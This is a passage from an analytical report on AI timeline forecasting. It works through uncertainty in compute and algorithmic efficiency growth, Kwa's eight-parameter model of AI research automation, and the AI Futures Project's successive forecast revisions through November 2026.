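The range of five- to 30-fold assumes that compute and efficiency are both at the low end of their ranges or both at the high end. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the width of the combined range is

w² = w_C² + w_A² + 2r × w_C × w_A

Here w_C and w_A are the widths for compute and efficiency on that scale, and r is the correlation between their errors.

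| Correlation | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap after five years | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 5- to 30-fold | 7,776-fold | 4.1 to 8.6 |
| r = 0 | 6.4- to 23-fold | 660-fold | 4.4 to 7.4 |
| r = −1 | 10- to 15-fold | 7.6-fold | 5.1 to 6.0 |

Errors in estimates of past compute growth and past efficiency growth are probably negatively correlated, because researchers observe the combined total, effective compute, more directly than either factor. The ECI trend implies that effective compute has grown about 8.6-fold a year. That fits efficiency doubling each year while compute grew 4.3-fold, or efficiency tripling while compute grew 2.9-fold. A forecaster who extends the total can ignore this split until the growth rate of one factor changes. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, effective compute would grow fourfold a year in the first case and sixfold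 in the second.

Errors in forecasts of future compute and efficiency are probably positively correlated. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so efficiency grows faster when compute does. If so, a forecaster who samples the two factors independently will get too narrow a range.

Feedback widens the range of possible gains by a given date but narrows the range of dates for a given gain. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute raises the growth rate, measured in powers of ten per year, by a tenth of its starting value. With starting rates of five- and 30-fold a year, the gap between the slow and fast cases after five years is over five million-fold, compared with 7,776-fold without feedback. But the millionfold gain arrives after 3.2 to 6.7 years, a spread of 3.5 years instead of 4.5, because feedback shortens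 the slow case by more years than the fast one. The range of dates widens only if the forecaster also doubts that the feedback exists. It then runs from 3.2 years, for the fast case with feedback, to 8.6 years, for the slow case without it.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa has built a model simple enough to follow most of these effects by hand. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* introduced it in February 2026. It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33, and it forecasts the share of AI research that AI can do:

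S′ = R × S^(1−b)

R = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ

f / (1−f) = (C × S / H)^v

As in the earlier model of the research loop, S is algorithmic efficiency, R is research output and b is the difficulty of finding new ideas. L is the human workforce, C is compute and f is the automated share of research. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1−f) times as much labour as it would without automation. That is twice as much when AI does half of the research, and 100 times as much when it does 99%. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, respectively.

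| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, b | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human workforce | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
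| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. Each of the many simulations draws a random value from each input's range. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, though Kwa gives the date as late 2032 in one passage and mid-2032 in another.

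Most of the plotted simulations reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s, but in most of them efficiency gains by 2035 range from 1,000-fold to ten million-fold. Research output varies less, from 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

#### A calculation by hand

At 50% automation the odds f/(1−f) are 1, and at 99% they are 99. Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), and if it grows at a constant rate,

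years from 50% to 99% = (1/v) × ln 99 / ln(yearly growth)

Compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If 1/v is 1.5, the last half of AI research needs about 1,000 times more effective compute, which takes 1.5 × ln 100 / ln 13, or 2.7 years. If 1/v is 4.2, it needs about 240 million times more, which takes 7.5 years.

| Share automated at the start | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
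|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 50% | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | 7.5 years |

If we start from 37.5% in January 2026 and set 1/v to 2.85, the middle of each range, we get a date in the second half of 2031. The full model's median is up to a year later, probably because growth in compute and staff slows after 2029.

Kwa's later estimate for Anthropic can be used to check the starting point. If coding agents raise researchers' output 2.5-fold, the formula 1/(1−f) implies that AI had automated 60% of the work by the second quarter of 2026. A company that started the year at 50%, the top of the range, would have reached about 60% by mid-year. If the estimate is correct, it moves the hand-calculated date only about half a year earlier. The estimate is also disputed and covers only one company.

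### Which assumptions move the date

Kwa tests sensitivity by fixing one parameter at a time, drawing the others from their ranges, and recording the median date of 99% automation. Slower automation (a higher 1/v) and steeper diminishing returns (a higher b) delay that date most. Setting b at 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and values of 1/v above 3.6 move it to 2036 or later. When 1/v is 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

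The division of returns between labour and compute has little effect here, despite the dispute about whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research. Both inputs grow quickly, because automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task and companies keep adding chips. Shifting weight from one input to the other therefore changes research output only modestly. The division would matter much more if compute stopped growing.

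Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties, yet the model fixes the starting rate of that progress at fivefold a year. With 1/v at 2.85, the hand calculation gives 7.9 years to go from 50% to 99% if efficiency doubles each year and 4.0 years if it rises tenfold. This range of almost four years is nearly as wide as the one produced by varying v. Raising compute growth from 2.6-fold to threefold, the figure Kwa used in July, shortens that time by only about 5%.

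With better data on automation, researchers could avoid part of the problem. The date depends on the product of v and the logarithm of the growth rate. That product is the yearly rise in the logarithm of the odds, which researchers could measure directly. Suppose AI automated 20% of research at one point and 37.5% a year later. The odds rose from 0.25 to 0.6, or 2.4-fold. At that pace they reach 99, which corresponds to 99% automation, after another 5.8 years, whether the cause was fast algorithmic progress or a high v.

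Kwa suggests repeated studies of how much AI speeds up work, or a yearly list of newly automated tasks. Until such data exist, nobody can test the model on the past, because AI automated very little of its own research before 2025.

### A parameter that moves the forecast by 21 years

The AI Futures Model originally had a less certain starting point, because it used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. METR reports that changing one of the model's parameters could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each successive doubling of the time horizon takes less, more or the same amount of effective compute.

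The effect is so large because the horizon must double many times. Lifland's median estimate was that an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of 125 working years, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site. Reaching that from half an hour, slightly above GPT-5's 80% horizon, takes 19 doublings. The table assumes that the next doubling takes four months and, unlike the model, measures difficulty in time instead of effective compute.

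| How doublings change | Horizon required | Doublings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 125 years | 19 | 2.9 years |
| Each takes the same time | 125 years | 19 | 6.3 years |
| Each takes the same time | 1 month | 8.4 | 2.8 years |

In the full model the gap widens further, because on a slower trend many of the required doublings come after growth in compute and staff has slowed. The size of the effect also depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the AI Futures Project found that steady doubling delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030.

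The bottom row of the table suggests that a 21-year swing overstates the real disagreement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site argued that a programmer might do ten years of programming in a 40-year career, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year projects would surpass any individual. Even one-month projects might be enough. On this view, the horizon can keep doubling steadily and never has to become infinite.

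Another commenter replied that an infinite horizon only means that AI can do things people couldn't do in any amount of time. The project accepted steady doubling with a lower requirement as a reasonable position. The two parameters should therefore change together, and few people would defend changing the doubling pattern while keeping the 125-year requirement.

Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the shape of the trend, and prefers direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Forecasters do seem to need that kind of evidence. But Kwa's narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate, because the model replaces a disputed trend with guesses about present automation and v, and the uncertainty will shrink only when someone measures them.

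### Why late dates spread out

In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, and the 90th is more than 52 years after it. Forecasters say such a distribution is right-skewed, or has a long right tail.

Some of the skew in arrival dates comes from arithmetic alone, because a drop in the growth rate delays a milestone by more than an equal rise brings it forward. If a milestone needs effective compute to grow by six powers of ten, and the median growth rate is one power of ten a year, it arrives in six years. It arrives in four years if the rate is 50% higher, and in 12 if the rate is 50% lower.

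The expected slowdown in compute growth and hiring lengthens the tail of the forecast further. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.1 powers of ten a year until 2029 and by 0.4 a year after that.

| Gain needed from the start of 2026 | Arrival at constant growth | Arrival with a slowdown in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 powers of ten | 2028 | 2028 |
| 6 powers of ten | 2031 | 2035 |
| 9 powers of ten | 2034 | 2043 |

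A forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions about what a milestone requires will therefore have a few years of uncertainty on the early side and many more on the late side. The possibility that the milestone needs a breakthrough extends the late side further, since the wait for a rare event has no fixed end. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

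New data won't always narrow a skewed forecast. The AI Futures Project expected the evidence of 2026 to reduce, on average, its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive. If the evidence pointed to the same date as before or an earlier one, the forecasters would probably become slightly more confident. If it pointed to a later date, they might become less confident, because more of the probability would fall in the years of slow growth.

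Sarma and colleagues recommend naming in advance the observations that would require revising a forecast. One of their examples is evidence that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, which they say would undermine the assumptions behind late dates. In the hand calculation above, 99% automation would still be between 2.7 and 7.5 years away at that point.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

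Varying a model's parameters can't reveal an error in its equations. Two equations may fit everything observed so far and still give very different results under the conditions a forecast describes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example of the constant-elasticity function in which ρ is −0.2, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between labour and compute. With compute fixed, adding labour can then raise research output by a factor of at most about 32, whereas there is no limit if ρ is zero.

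| Increase in labour, compute fixed | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 6.0-fold |
| Million-fold | 1,000-fold | 24-fold |

Research output can be measured only roughly, so data from a tenfold increase could hardly distinguish the two. Kwa's model sets ρ at zero, and the AI Futures Model's median is −0.15. Kwa argues that the choice of ρ matters little for the date of 99% automation, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold before then. The table supports this, and also shows why the choice matters much more after full automation, when labour could grow far faster than compute.

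The ceiling on automation is another structural choice. In Kwa's model, the share of research that AI automates approaches 100% but never reaches it, which Kwa intends as a conservative assumption. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

With 13-fold growth and a 1/v of 2.85, as before, a curve with a ceiling of 105% goes from 50% to complete automation in about 3.4 years, while Kwa's curve takes 5.1 years to reach 99%. We can't tell from today's partly automated research which curve is right near full automation.

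Forecasters mostly deal with such doubts by judgement. Brendan Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, as the AI Futures Project reports. A mixture can express the same doubt:

chance = trust in the model × model's chance + (1 − trust) × chance if the model is wrong

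Someone who gave the model 80% weight, and otherwise expected a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035, would arrive at Halstead's numbers. Halstead didn't say he used this method, but it is useful because it makes forecasters state what they would expect if the model were wrong.

Halstead handled the later stages more explicitly. The model leaves out the automation of chip production, which could shorten a slow takeoff, so Halstead capped the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. These corrections make very long and very short takeoffs less likely, whereas doubts about the date of the Automated Coder mostly lengthen the tail of that forecast.

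### Conditions attached to forecasts

A forecast can look more certain than it is because it leaves out some possible futures. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". A technical forecast can reasonably set aside a deliberate slowdown because it is a political or commercial decision. By a wall, Kwa means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, no new architecture arrives, and companies find nothing else worth spending on. A wall is therefore a possible outcome of the factors the model is meant to forecast, and excluding it removes many of the futures in which superhuman AI researchers arrive late.

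The AI Futures Project first stated explicitly in its 2026 update that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Forecasts from before and after the update may therefore not be directly comparable.

To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to add the missing cases:

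P(by date) = P(no slowdown) × P(by date if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by date if slowdown)

Halstead's forecast is a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule that out would lower the forecast to 48%. If half of such slowdowns came too late or were too weak to change the 60% chance, the forecast would be 54%.

Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts to state conditions of this kind, because officials can't tell from a bare probability whether their decisions would change it. They also find that the framing of a question can shift the dates given in surveys by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone's definition stays the same. Readers should therefore check the wording and conditions before treating two different dates as a disagreement about technology.

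### What matters most at two, five and ten years

The table roughly compares the ranges used in this section by showing how far apart the ends of each range are, assuming that errors in growth rates persist. The bottom row compares the gains in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% automation at the two ends of Kwa's range for 1/v.

| Source of uncertainty | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
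|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth, 2.5- to 5-fold a year | 4-fold | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency growth, 2- to 6-fold a year | 9-fold | 243-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Effective compute needed for 99% automation | 240,000-fold | 240,000-fold | 240,000-fold |

The ranking that follows is an inference from these figures and from the evidence on each factor, not the output of a published model.

Over two years, the main uncertainty about automation is how much work a given gain in capability lets AI take over. In the figures below, a higher 1/v means that the same gain automates less. Suppose AI does half of AI research today and effective compute grows 13-fold a year. After two years, people would still do 3% of the work if 1/v is 1.5, and 23% if it is 4.2. If 1/v is fixed at 2.85 and growth varies from five- to 30-fold a year, the range is narrower, from 24% down to 8%. The supply of compute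 adds the least uncertainty because most of the chips will come from plants that already exist. Forecasting a benchmark index doesn't require converting capability into work, so the main risk there is a change in the trend's slope.

Over five years, efficiency growth becomes much more important, and the strength of the feedback from automated research starts to affect it. A five-year forecast made at the end of 2026 also extends into the expected slowdown in compute growth. If compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2029 and then twofold, after five years it will be a quarter of what it would have been without the slowdown. The loss in effective compute would be larger if the best new methods work only at greater scale. At five years, uncertainty about how much effective compute 99% automation requires is still larger than uncertainty about growth. Uncertainty about growth becomes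 the larger of the two after about seven years.

Over ten years, the largest technical uncertainties are how fast ideas get harder to find and whether research can keep accelerating with limited compute. Infrequent or slow developments also have more time to affect progress. If breakthroughs arrive once every five years on average, the chance of at least one is 33% over two years and 86% over ten. Within ten years, robots could be helping to build chip plants. The possibility of a deliberate slowdown also becomes harder to ignore. Assuming a 5% chance each year, the chance that one has begun is 10% after two years, 23% after five and 40% after ten.

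## How past forecasts fared and what was revised

Most people who forecast AI progress over the past two years underestimated it. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) checks 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made his formal forecasts as a member of LEAP, which sends monthly surveys to superforecasters, the public, and experts such as computer scientists and economists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

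| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
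| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests adjusting their forecasts, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, yet AI reached the level he expected for 2030 more than three years early. One of his mistakes was treating percentage points as equal steps. Under the S-shaped formula behind the ECI, going from 2% to 4% takes about 3.5 times as much added capability as going from 10% to 12%, and nearly as much as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points for each later year will therefore produce a forecast that is far too low.

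Todd's other mistake was that he often chose a value halfway between the old pace and the faster pace since 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes late that year.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The usual way to score a probability like this is

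Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Todd's 7% scores 0.86, while a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than their number suggests. The same acceleration raised scores in mathematics, in programming and on METR's tasks, so a forecaster who missed it would be wrong on all three. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were still within his stated range, but in the other two he greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

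### Older tournaments and newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored an older and broader set of forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

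The 38 questions were the short-term ones, so they are little help in judging who is right about 2050. Forecasters also haven't always erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) studied predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where 69 of 111 AI questions had clear answers by then. It cites a 2021 analysis of 64 such questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who now moves every forecast earlier to correct for past caution is therefore relying on evidence from only the last few years.

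Group medians also hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, which looks far more accurate than the median forecast. The institute plans to check whether forecasters who were right on such questions also hold different views on other topics.

Superforecasters didn't predict the slowest progress on every question. LEAP's members forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting world events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI already matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats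 some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. That is a fair objection to the benchmark, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, a live contest with hundreds of entrants. AI systems came first, second and fifth there in September.

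### Which factors forecasters misjudged

The older structural models erred mostly in their inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the main premise of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, that more effective compute would produce more capable AI, has held up well. But the report's forecast of around 2050 now looks about 20 years too late. Underestimating the growth rate alone could cause an error of about that size. If effective compute grows twice as fast as expected, measured in powers of ten, a 30-year wait becomes 15 years, and the forecast moves from 2050 to 2035.

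Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Tom Davidson assumed in his 2023 model. The AI Futures Project says that updating the inputs moves the model's date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The "20 years too late" verdict is provisional because AGI hasn't arrived and the comparison is with newer forecasts.

Some much older forecasts also used computing power, and the AI Futures Project thinks they have held up surprisingly well. Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

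Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have badly underestimated growth in investment. They expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by no more than about 11% a year, while compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has recently grown three- to fourfold. Because LEAP's members joined after the spending boom had begun, they made a different mistake, mostly underestimating how long the gains from reasoning models and reinforcement learning would last. In mathematics, Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

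Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue mostly erred in one direction, but forecasts of real-world effects did not. People used AI at work slightly more than LEAP's members had expected. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated how much AI would help researchers in its early stages. Second Thoughts cites the scenario's self-assessment, in which AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted amount, while the revenue of leading AI companies was 80% of the prediction.

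Revenue later exceeded the scenario's forecast, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025 because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The scenario also overestimated the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario's task length for 80% success is more than 100 times what agents manage inside AI companies.

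### From *AI 2027* to December 2025

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail, so readers can see why it changed its forecast dates. In 2021 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, described how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario, judges him mostly right. Among the misses, he expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

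In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later. The most likely year often comes before the median when a forecast has a long right tail. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls in 2029.

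The project's main milestone at the time was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The original model, with median settings, predicted this for January 2027. The December 2025 model, with Eli Lifland's settings, predicted it for December 2031.

| Reason for the five-year delay | Approximate size |
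|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this delay came from new data, which showed that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. Most of the rest came from corrections to the model. The original version implicitly assumed that ideas never get harder to find, so doubling the speed of research would double the growth of efficiency forever. It also contained a bug that made AI's help with research rise too early. Lifland's own median moved much less, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to mid-2032 for the slightly easier Automated Coder, because he had already distrusted the original model.

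Some critics took the later dates as proof that the scenario had been wrong all along. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote in November 2025 that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that the forecast had never rested on sound analysis. The errors in the model support part of his criticism. But the dates moved mostly because of those errors, not because AI slowed down, so the change was weak evidence for his confident prediction about 2027.

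### From early 2026 to November 2026

Within about three months, the AI Futures Project moved the dates earlier again, bringing Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. New data played a much larger part this time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of METR's revised tasks and the scores of new models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

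Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, which would account for about six months of the change, or roughly a third, if the horizon doubled steadily every four months. He was responding to new evidence, but the size of the reduction was a matter of judgement.

In August the project added the evidence from revenue and coding speed-ups described earlier, and its forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. It judged that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can fully automate AI research, would arrive before 2029.

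Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report on Anthropic. All the project's forecasters now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

| Date of revision | Lifland's median | Main new data | Main changes to the method |
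|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | Slightly slower growth in the 80% time horizon | Harder ideas, limits on compute, slower growth in inputs |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons | New settings for the time horizon |
| August 2026 | SAR in about 2030 | Staff surveys and revenue | Two new ways to date the Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Simple extrapolations, and a filter on the model's simulations |

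The November revision is larger than it looks because the milestone changed between forecasts. A SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder because it needs good research taste as well as coding ability.

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They kept the model's equations and settings but used only the simulations that matched that speed-up. They also tried several simpler methods.

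| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gains in output that staff report | Mid-2028 |

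The February date is the least convincing. When the researchers also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model's dates became later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most of the simulations they had kept. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods give roughly similar results, but most depend on evidence from a single company.

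### The dispute over the November revision

Much of this rests on evidence that the public can't see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR and is alarmed by its findings, also wants far more and better evidence. Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

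How much the report should change a forecast depends on how surprising and how reliable its findings are. Suppose someone starts with the model's 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold, and thinks METR would be ten times as likely to report one if it were real as if it were not. The chance then rises to 29%. It would reach 50% if METR were 24 times as likely to report one. Using only the simulations that match the reported estimate in effect treats that estimate as certain. Forecasters could reasonably distrust the 4% because the findings were surprising, but they would then also have less reason to trust the same model's next predictions.

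The estimate of AI's share matters just as much. Under Tadepalli's argument about extra compute, described earlier, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is much closer to what forecasters had expected. For example, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger called thezvi above.

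Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are somewhat too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and says it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same. On this view, the report justifies only a small revision for anyone who had believed the companies.

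Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives a similarly early forecast. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, though possibly for a different milestone. Christiano says his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress than occurred.

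METR's report and AI's performance in mathematics and computer science changed Christiano's mind. He thinks the advances in those two fields in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects AI to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but points out that it also attracts far more investment. The comparison with mathematics is a good reason to take the possibility of sudden progress seriously, but it is less useful for predicting the date because machine learning depends more on compute.

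Among the sceptics, Mother Jones notes that OpenAI, which published fuller data than Anthropic, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. These objections are stronger against a SAR arriving in 2027 than against fast progress in general, which OpenAI's data also show.

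### What frequent revision says about reliability

A forecast that never changed while new evidence came in would be worse than one that moved. What matters is whether forecasters change their minds by the right amount. If they weigh evidence correctly, they can't know in advance which way their next revision will go, because they would already have made it. In addition, the changes in a probability should satisfy

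average total of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

where p is the first probability and the total includes the final move to 0 or 1. A forecast that starts at 30% should produce a total of 0.21 on average. If it goes from 30% to 10%, back to 30% and then to 60%, the total is already 0.17, and the final move should add another 0.24 on average. One path like this could be bad luck, but a forecaster who did the same on many questions would be overreacting. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates too few times, and for too many different milestones, for anyone to apply the test properly.

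Its revisions suggest that its ranges were too narrow. The original model gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before its median date, but the December 2025 model put the chance of arrival by that same date at 9%. Less than a year later, METR's estimate of the speed-up fell in the top 4% of the new model's range. Two surprises of that size, in opposite directions, are a good reason to widen the November forecast as well.

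The direction of the revisions is more reassuring, because Kokotajlo had said beforehand what would change his mind. In December 2025 he wrote that he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept up their pace, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. He expected progress to slow. Instead, time horizons kept growing fast and revenue growth stayed close to the fourfold rate, so he moved his dates earlier.

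The project's forecasters expect a SAR within about a year, which will provide a more direct test. Someone who gives this a 60% chance will get a Brier score of 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, but a single result can't show whether 60% was a sensible figure. People may also dispute whether a SAR has arrived, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company could do without its human researchers. A deliberate slowdown would void the forecast.
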